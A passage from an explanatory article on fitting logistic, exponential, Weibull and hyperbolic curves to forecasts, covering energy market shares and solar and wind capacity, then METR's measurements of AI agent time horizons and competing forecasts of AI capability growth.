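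Devezas and colleagues tried to make the model fit again by treating efficiency as another energy source. If the world produces 1.5 times as much economic output per unit of energy as it did in the starting year, they divide each fossil fuel's share by 1.5 and count the difference as efficiency's share. A fuel with 45 percent of the market then gets 30 percent, and the other 15 goes to efficiency. Output per unit of energy rose by about 45 percent worldwide between 1970 and 2000, so the adjustment is large. They also merged oil and gas into one source. With these changes, the shares again roughly followed logistic curves.

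Modis, a forecaster who has used logistic curves for decades, rejected the old model more firmly, calling it "unquestionably no longer valid". He traces the first deviations to the mid-1960s, before the oil shocks. Supporters had dismissed the deviations as temporary, and IIASA researchers still used the original version in 2002. Modis then built a new version on data from 1965 to 2020, merging oil with coal on the grounds that both are heavy polluters and leaving gas separate. The new version also gave roughly straight lines.

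So one repaired model groups oil with gas, and the other groups it with coal. Both groupings have a sensible justification, but their good fit is weak evidence about the energy market, because a forecaster who can choose the groups after seeing the data has a good chance of finding some that fit.

Modis's forecasts are a better test, and the first results are mixed. He expected oil and coal together to supply 332 exajoules in 2025, slightly less than in 2022, but they supplied 367. He expected 160 exajoules from gas, which supplied 151. His data ended in 2020, when the pandemic had cut energy use, which may explain part of the error. He also expected solar power to overtake wind in about 2024, and it did in 2025. He forecasts that by 2050 solar will supply 26 percent of all energy, and coal and oil together only 30 percent.

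### A ceiling for solar and wind

Market shares have a known ceiling of 100 percent, but installed capacity does not, so a logistic forecast has to estimate one from the data, as Pearl did. Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015. They forecast that combined capacity would level off at about 1.6 terawatts around 2030, or at most 1.8 terawatts if they included the industry's own forecasts for the next few years. They thought this would probably supply much less than 10 percent of the world's energy in 2030, and warned that such a low share would make it hard to meet the climate targets agreed in Paris in 2015. They acknowledged that the forecast was uncertain, since new technology could change the course of growth.

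The world passed 1.8 terawatts (1,800 gigawatts) in 2022. The table compares their ceilings with the capacity at the end of 2025, from the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026). Hansen and colleagues also fitted exponential curves, and the fourth column extends the 2015 capacity at the growth rates they estimated. All figures in the table are in gigawatts.

| | Capacity in 2015 | Logistic ceiling (95% range) | Exponential, 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
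|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 229 | 314 to 397 | 4,600 to 7,600 | 2,397 |
| Wind | 433 | 640 to 832 | 2,400 to 3,200 | 1,291 |
| Both | 662 | 1,218 to 1,633 | 7,000 to 10,800 | 3,688 |

Solar capacity is now six times the top of the range that Hansen and colleagues forecast for its ceiling. The world added 510 gigawatts in 2025 alone, according to PV Tech's *IRENA* (2026), more than their ceiling for total solar capacity. The exponential forecast, however, was too high for both solar and wind, by a factor of two to three for solar. For wind, the logistic ceiling was closer to actual capacity than the exponential was. Percentage growth was falling, as Hansen and colleagues said, but it was not about to reach zero as they expected.

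The fits by Hansen and colleagues show the same bias as the early fits to Sandberg and colleagues' simulated outbreak. Hansen and colleagues' data ended in 2015, and they put the combined inflection point between 2015 and 2017. Twice the 2015 capacity is 1,324 gigawatts, which is well inside their range for the ceiling.

They had checked the method on older technologies. Logistic curves fitted to data from before 1985 gave ceilings for nuclear power worldwide and hydropower in Europe that were within 20 percent of the eventual levels. But by their own estimates, nuclear power had passed its inflection point in 1982 or 1983 and European hydropower in the 1960s. The check therefore covered only technologies whose growth had already begun to slow, and their ceilings are much easier to forecast than that of solar power.

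Hansen and colleagues listed possible reasons for a ceiling. One is that solar panels in the same region all produce most of their power around midday, which lowers the price of electricity when they have the most to sell. Others are the cost of solar power without subsidies, the energy needed to build the equipment, and the growing need to replace old panels and turbines. The researchers acknowledged that their data could not show whether any of these was having an effect. The mechanisms are real, but none of them implies a ceiling of 1.6 terawatts.

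The physicist Kristoffer Rypdal objected to the statistics within a year. In *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred* (2017), he added a single data point, for 2016, to the solar series, and the fitted logistic curve shifted markedly. The curve shifted because an ordinary least-squares fit minimizes squared errors in gigawatts. A 10 percent error is 23 gigawatts in 2015 but only 0.13 gigawatts in 2000, so the 2015 error counts about 30,000 times as much once squared. The last few observations therefore determine the ceiling. When Rypdal instead fitted the logarithm of capacity, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight, the new data point made almost no difference. He concluded that the data could not distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential.

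Falling percentage growth does not imply a ceiling. *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) compares the exponential and logistic curves with a power law, under which capacity grows in proportion to time raised to a fixed power. If capacity grows with the cube of time, it grows by about 30 percent a year after ten years and 15 percent after twenty, but it never stops growing. Solar capacity grew by about 26 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, slower than the 35 to 42 percent implied by Hansen and colleagues' exponential fit, but with no sign of a ceiling.

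### Low projections without a fitted curve

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, also repeatedly underestimated solar power, though it used a detailed model of energy markets and policies instead of a fitted curve. The main scenarios in its World Energy Outlook had annual solar installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising. A logistic curve gives roughly constant annual additions near its inflection point, so these scenarios in effect put the inflection point at the present, as Hansen and colleagues' fit did. The scenarios were partly conditional on the policies of the time, and governments later strengthened their support for solar power. This explains only part of the error, because solar panels also became cheaper faster than most models assumed.

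A logistic comparison had already suggested that such models might be too cautious. In *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, Wilson (2010) fitted logistic curves to the past growth of a range of energy technologies, measuring the capacity each reached and the time it took to grow from 10 to 90 percent of that level. Technologies that grew larger took longer, and the relationship was similar for old and new technologies. Wilson then fitted the same curves to future scenarios from an IIASA energy model, where low-carbon technologies generally grew more slowly than the historical relationship would allow, even under strict limits on carbon emissions. He thought the most likely cause was cautious assumptions in the model.

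Wilson used the curve to summarize past growth and compare it with proposed growth, not to predict a ceiling for any technology. This use remains valid even if no technology follows a logistic exactly. His finding concerned low-carbon technologies in general, so it was not a forecast of the solar boom, but it pointed in the right direction when many energy models did not.

### Countries past their inflection point

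Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell and their colleagues used S-shaped curves more carefully in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko et al., 2021). They fitted growth curves to individual countries, picked out those where growth had already stopped accelerating, and estimated the fastest growth each of these had reached. They did not try to estimate a ceiling for the world.

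Maximum growth is much easier to estimate than the ceiling once the curve has passed its inflection point, because the steepest part is already in the data. Different S-shaped curves fitted to those data may disagree about the ceiling, but they will give nearly the same maximum growth. Before the inflection point, maximum growth is as uncertain as the ceiling, because the two are proportional on a logistic curve.

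Cherp and colleagues measured growth as a percentage of a country's total electricity supply. Growth in onshore wind typically peaked at 0.8 percent a year, with the middle half of countries between 0.6 and 1.1 percent. Growth in solar typically peaked at 0.6 percent, with the middle half between 0.4 and 0.9 percent. Countries that adopted the technologies later went through the stages of growth faster but did not reach higher maximum rates. Some climate scenarios required solar power to grow by more than 3.3 percent of the world's electricity supply every year. In Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* (2021), Cherp said there might be natural limits to how fast wind and solar power can expand.

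The Energy Institute's figures for 2025 allow a rough check. Wind power produced 8.4 percent of the world's electricity after growing by 8.2 percent, so it added about 0.6 percent of total supply in the year. That is at the lower end of the range Cherp and colleagues found for onshore wind. Solar power produced 8.7 percent after growing by 30 percent, so it added about 2 percent of total supply. This global rate includes countries with hardly any solar panels, yet it is more than twice the peak rate in most of the leading countries. It is still well below the 3.3 percent in the most demanding scenarios.

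A country can pass an apparent inflection point and then speed up again. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* assumes that growth in each country follows a single S-shaped curve. European solar power shows how that assumption can fail. Hansen and colleagues fitted a curve with an inflection point in 2010 or 2011 and a ceiling of about 100 gigawatts. In 2015, after several years of slowing growth, capacity stood at 97 gigawatts, but Europe has since installed more than three times that amount. Governments had cut their subsidies in the early 2010s, and installations recovered once panels became cheap enough to sell without subsidies.

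## Radioactive decay and the success rate of AI agents

The forecasts so far all concern quantities that rise, at least for a while, but the curve for radioactive decay describes a fall. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Toby Ord used this curve to explain why AI agents do worse on longer tasks. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, and responding to the results. If agents fail the way atoms decay, each has a half-life, and a forecaster who knows it can calculate the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.

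Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take many hours. A program scores every answer.

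For most of the tasks, METR first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task with successful attempts of one hour and four hours has a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, the chance of success is

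p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls with length. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. They are even when t = h, and every doubling of task length divides them by the same factor. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling, which is a β of 0.87. Each doubling then divides the odds by e^0.6, or 1.8, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 35 percent of two-hour tasks.

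METR's curve for success rate is Verhulst's S-shaped curve flipped to fall instead of rise, with the logarithm of task length in place of time. METR borrowed it from psychometrics, where testers use it to relate a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. METR replaced difficulty with human working time.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, METR's curve gave a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons have grown quickly from one model generation to the next, and in January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks to keep up.

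### Ord's half-life

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Then

p = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50 percent time horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

He justified the curve by treating a task as a chain of steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, where one failed step ruins the whole attempt. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish 37 percent of 100-step tasks and 13 percent of 200-step tasks. The steps don't have to be equal, as long as the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on its total length. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work by doing it twice. If it has a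 50 percent chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing both.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. The exponential curves fit some agents better than METR's curves and others worse. Overall they fit about as well, using one constant per agent instead of two. Ord also checked the 80 percent horizon, which under a constant hazard rate must be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32 percent, of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 25 percent, a difference Ord judged to be within the margin of error.

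On Ord's curve, the 80 percent horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues reported that it was four to six times shorter across their models. If the difference were random noise, some models should have had a ratio below 3.1. Part of the gap came from METR's regression, which until March 2026 included an extra term that made all the curves slightly too shallow and so lowered the 80 percent horizons.

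Ord noticed a larger discrepancy for people. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would give them a 0.4 percent success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the data might combine people with different half-lives, which would also slow the decline. METR warns that the human figures are artificially low, because its payment scheme encouraged testers to guess or give up early.

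### A hazard rate that changes with task length

Ord had asked for a formal statistical test. Gus Hamilton supplied one in January 2026 by fitting METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out. In terms of the 50 percent horizon it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1). When k = 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. When k is above 1, the rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for aging machines, and when k is below 1, it falls. With k = 0.6, the hazard rate eight hours into a task is 44 percent of the rate after one hour.

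The Weibull curve always fits at least as well as the exponential, because the exponential is the special case where the Weibull's shape parameter, k, equals 1. A slightly better fit would therefore have been weak evidence against the exponential. The estimates of k were stronger evidence, because they were below 1 for every model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. If the true value were 1, some estimates should have been above it.

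For people, k was about 0.37. A Weibull curve with that k and a 1.5-hour horizon gives a 22 percent success rate on 12-hour tasks, which agrees with the human results that Ord's curve could not explain. Newer models had longer horizons, but their k was not noticeably closer to the human value.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, writing that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate and that the consistency of Hamilton's estimates had convinced him. The k estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. The model had an excellent 50 percent horizon but only an average 80 percent horizon, so he had expected its k to be close to the human value, but it was similar to that of other agents. Ord thought the data for any single model might be too noisy, which is a reason not to rely on small differences in k between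 models.

### Three curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon

The table compares Ord's original curve, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, all for an agent whose 50 percent horizon is one hour.

| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-minute tasks | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 77% |
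| Success on 1-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0.002% | 3% | 8% |
| 80 percent horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99 percent horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |

If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 2^(−4), or 6 percent, on four-hour tasks. With the Weibull curve, the exponent is 4^0.6, or 2.3, instead of 4, and the success rate is 20 percent. In METR's curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles, so two doublings turn even odds into odds of 1 to 3.3, or 23 percent.

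Four-hour tasks are enough to distinguish constant hazard from the other two curves, but not to distinguish those two from each other. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven, and METR's fitted slightly better overall. In March 2026, METR (2026) tested several curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. METR's curve did best when all models shared one slope. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard version, which fits a separate slope to each model.

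The two curves differ more on very easy tasks, but detecting the difference takes a lot of data. On one-minute tasks, they predict success rates of 94 and 97 percent. With 200 such tasks, chance alone would move the observed rate by about 1.4 percentage points, so the gap would barely show. METR's suite has 228 tasks, spread over lengths from seconds to 30 hours. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1 percent of them. If 2 percent of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

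Data on long tasks are also scarce. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

The logistic, normal and Cauchy curves that Feller compared also agreed in the middle and diverged at the ends. The ends matter here because much useful work requires very reliable agents. In the table, the 99 percent horizon from the Weibull curve is about a sixth of the one from METR's curve. Ord reports that it was a twentieth in Hamilton's fits to real models. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he says nobody knows which curve is right.

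Estimates of the 80 percent horizon also differ. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 80 percent horizons of recent models rose by as much as 100 percent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that the published figures overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten, because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A factor of ten is probably too large, because METR's curve is fitted to results from easy and hard tasks together and already reflects much of that variation.

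### Why the hazard rate seems to fall

Physicists can watch one sample of atoms decay over time, but METR records only whether each attempt succeeded, so the hazard rate at a given hour has to be inferred by comparing different tasks. For this reason, a k below 1 does not show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

Unlike atoms of one isotope, those tasks differ from one another. If an agent has a constant hazard rate on each task, but the rate varies between tasks, the combined curve will flatten as if k were below 1, just as it does for a mixture of components with different half-lives. Ord raised this possibility in 2025.

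Repeated attempts show how much tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3 percent of the time.

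*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI systems. In 83 percent of cases, a system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. METR's curve would predict about 60 percent if the attempts were independent.

Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which task the agent receives. Ord's chain of steps can accommodate this if some steps are always beyond the agent, because a longer task is more likely to contain one of them. Success would still fall exponentially with length across many tasks, but the half-life would reflect the share of steps the agent can't do.

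The distinction affects how much users gain by having an agent retry a failed task. If failures were as random as radioactive decay, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a task would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5 percent of the time. But GPT-5 would have failed on a third of the tasks near its horizon no matter how many times it tried.

Errors in task length flatten the curve just as a mixture of tasks does. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. If METR records half the true length of a task, the agent seems to fail on it at twice the normal rate per minute.

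METR made a rough correction for this noise in the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model it had measured. The correction lowered the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon from about ten to about six, still well above the 3.1 that constant hazard requires. METR says the correction is very uncertain.

A few failures on easy tasks also change the estimated horizons a lot. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. That drop is an artifact of the method, since better results on easy tasks can't make an agent worse at hard ones. The fitted curve became steeper to match the short tasks, which lowered the estimate.

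Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. An early version of GPT-4 repeated the same failed action in 12 of its 31 failures, while the newer o1 did so in only 2 of 32. This suggests that newer agents can recover from some mistakes, whereas in Ord's chain any failed step is final.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that in models answering without extended reasoning, earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps, so risk grew during an attempt. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, stayed relatively accurate even at its hundredth turn. Both results are compatible with Hamilton's, because an agent could become more error-prone during each attempt while differences between tasks still produced a k below 1.

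### Minutes or difficulty

Ord's hazard rate is the chance of failure per minute, but METR says the time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

The length of a task also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real problems in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. One problem, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the agents did not succeed in about 30 attempts. Unlike an atom's half-life, an agent's half-life would therefore depend on who is timed, and would be many times shorter in maintainers'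 minutes than in contractors'.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems from which systems had solved it, then compared this with human working time. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human working time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of two-minute tasks should succeed on 0.9^15, or 21 percent, of 30-minute tasks. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 59 percent. If difficulty is nearly flat over this range, the true figure should be close to 90 percent.

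One possible reason is that people spend much of a short task on steps that don't make the task harder for an AI system. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of their testers and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25 to 75 percent of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length, using one flexible curve shared by all the systems. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's form on all 12 of their measures, and the improvement was largest for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

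Over the whole suite, human time still predicts difficulty well. METR's study of other fields suggests this happens when longer tasks contain more steps, as Ord's argument requires. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos under two minutes and 67 percent of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects the decline was small because a question about a long video needs about as many steps as one about a short video. In a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success rate had no significant relationship with what the client paid, so price was no better as a substitute for difficulty. METR advises against calculating a horizon for such tasks.

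*BRIDGE* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It estimates a task's difficulty from the results of AI models, then converts that difficulty into human time, so that researchers can estimate the length of new tasks without timing people. Such a conversion would be least reliable for tasks like those between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's suite, where tasks of nearly the same difficulty take people widely different amounts of time.

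## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic fits to AI capability

Ord's half-life describes how one agent performs on tasks of different lengths. Forecasters mostly want to know how the time horizon changes from one model to the next. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which amounts to assuming exponential growth. Other researchers have fitted logistic or hyperbolic curves to much the same data.

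### METR's exponential

In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of its later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

| Date of estimate | Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
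| March 2025 | since 2019, 170 tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019, enlarged suite for newer models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | largely software tasks, including harder new ones | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January estimates depend heavily on the starting year, and some of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

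Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in each task's length. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

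METR borrowed the exponential curve because it fitted the data. Ord's model, which treats a task as a chain of steps, suggests a possible reason for the fit. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate fell by a steady percentage each year, the horizon would grow exponentially. Agents do not fit the model exactly, so this is only a rough justification.

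The exponential has also held up as a forecast in one small test. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra allowed for the recent speed-up. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the longest horizon reported by Kinniment and colleagues was 27 hours, close to the original guess, though the match is rough because METR had changed the tasks in between.

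### A logistic curve with its ceiling at three hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

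The choice of scale probably explains much of the difference. METR minimizes squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimized them in the horizon itself. Their fit therefore depends mostly on the largest values, as did the logistic fit to solar capacity that Rypdal criticized. The same percentage error counts about 1,000 times as much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, as for the first GPT-4, so a few models from 2025 determine where the curve bends.

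On the scale Ge and colleagues chose, their logistic curve fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes against 18. But the comparison favored the logistic, because they had fitted it to minimize this error and METR had fitted its exponential to minimize a different one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it.

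Their argument does not depend only on the fit. They think two technologies lie behind the trend. One is the base model, which improved as companies used more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, which companies train into a model so that it works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example. In their model the two multiply:

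h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here h is the horizon, b is the quality of the base model, and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. If b stops improving and γ₂ is 9, the horizon still grows tenfold as r rises from 0 to 1, and a plot of h alone would not show that b had stopped improving.

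Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several technologies with evenly spaced inflection points at first grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate then falls as each technology matures, and the product levels off after the last one matures. Their model, fitted to METR's data, put the inflection point of base models in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The fitted curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

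They said their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Comparing their curve with later models is still fair because they asked for that kind of check.

METR's estimates on either side of June 2025 were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point. Its ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 289 minutes on the original tasks and 320 on the enlarged suite. Those scores alone could have been noise, because the lower end of METR's range was below 200 minutes in both cases. Opus 4.6 was much harder to dismiss. METR published its estimate of 12 hours eleven days after the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues, and the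 whole range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was above the ceiling. The 27 hours of November 2026 are about eight times the ceiling.

The two-technology curve continues past 2025 and allows for later growth if there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect one. This is sensible, but it makes their model difficult to refute. Yule defended Pearl's law in a similar way, by allowing a new logistic cycle to begin whenever growth sped up. Ge and colleagues' model is useful as a reminder to ask what is driving growth, but much less useful for predicting when growth will stop.

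METR rejects the logistic for a simpler reason: it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and a ceiling fitted before then is unreliable.

### Doublings that get shorter

Several forecasters have argued that AI capability is growing faster than exponentially. In March 2025 METR found, using models released up to then, that an exponential fitted its time horizons better than a hyperbola did. In August a post on the forum LessWrong reported that a hyperbola reaching infinity within a few years fitted better, but another user, gjm, found a serious error in the analysis and concluded that the exponential was the better fit.

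Comparisons of exponential and hyperbolic fits are easy to get wrong because each curve becomes a straight line on a different scale. An exponential is straight on a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon, and the simplest hyperbola is straight on a plot of its reciprocal. A least-squares line fitted to the reciprocals gives the most weight to the weakest models, since an error of a few seconds in a very short horizon changes its reciprocal greatly. A fair test has to fit and judge both curves on the same scale.

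The best-known accelerating forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. Its supporting forecast gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

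4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After n doublings, the time elapsed is t = 40(1 − 0.9ⁿ). Solving for n and substituting it into h = h₀ · 2ⁿ gives

h = h₀/(1 − t/40)^6.6

where h₀ is the starting horizon. This is the same functional form as von Foerster's formula for population, with an exponent of 6.6 where his was 0.99. The table shows how many times the horizon multiplies on this curve and on an exponential with the same first doubling.

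| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite |

After a year the two curves differ by about 30 percent, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single new model. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

The blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. One of its main objections is that the starting horizon, h₀, multiplies the whole curve but does not affect the date at which it becomes infinite. An AI system limited to one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon in the same 40 months as one that could manage one-hour tasks. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed 10 percent and the first doubling time, and titotal argued that the forecasters had given too little reason for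 such a curve.

They had a reason to expect some acceleration. A time horizon, unlike a population, can be infinite. If an AI system succeeded on at least half of the tasks at every length, its success curve would never fall below 50 percent and its horizon would be infinite, without any physical quantity being infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date. So if AI systems will one day match people on tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This argument is sound, but it does not show when the acceleration starts, and it gives no support to the figure of 10 percent.

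The early evidence went against the accelerating curve. In August, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Another forum user replied that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year and doubted that any model would come close, and none did. A METR researcher later gave 42 minutes as the 80 percent horizon of what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, about a sixth of the four hours.

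Forecasters can now use estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as curves fitted to capability data. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who include some of the people behind *AI 2027*, calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of their scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. They now expect that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

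Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, much as output feeds back into technology in Roodman's model of the world economy. Hyperbolic growth needs this kind of feedback, so it is a stronger argument for a hyperbola than a close fit is. But outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

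The other gap concerns the size of the speed-up from feedback, which has to keep growing as the models improve to produce a hyperbola. A one-time speed-up of 1.7 shortens the doubling time but leaves the curve exponential. Lifland and colleagues added an assumed speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 to their model, which would mean a rapid rise by November, but two values are too few to support a curve with much confidence. METR's shorter doubling times also aren't evidence for the feedback on their own, because they go back to 2023 and 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research.

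### Comparing the curves

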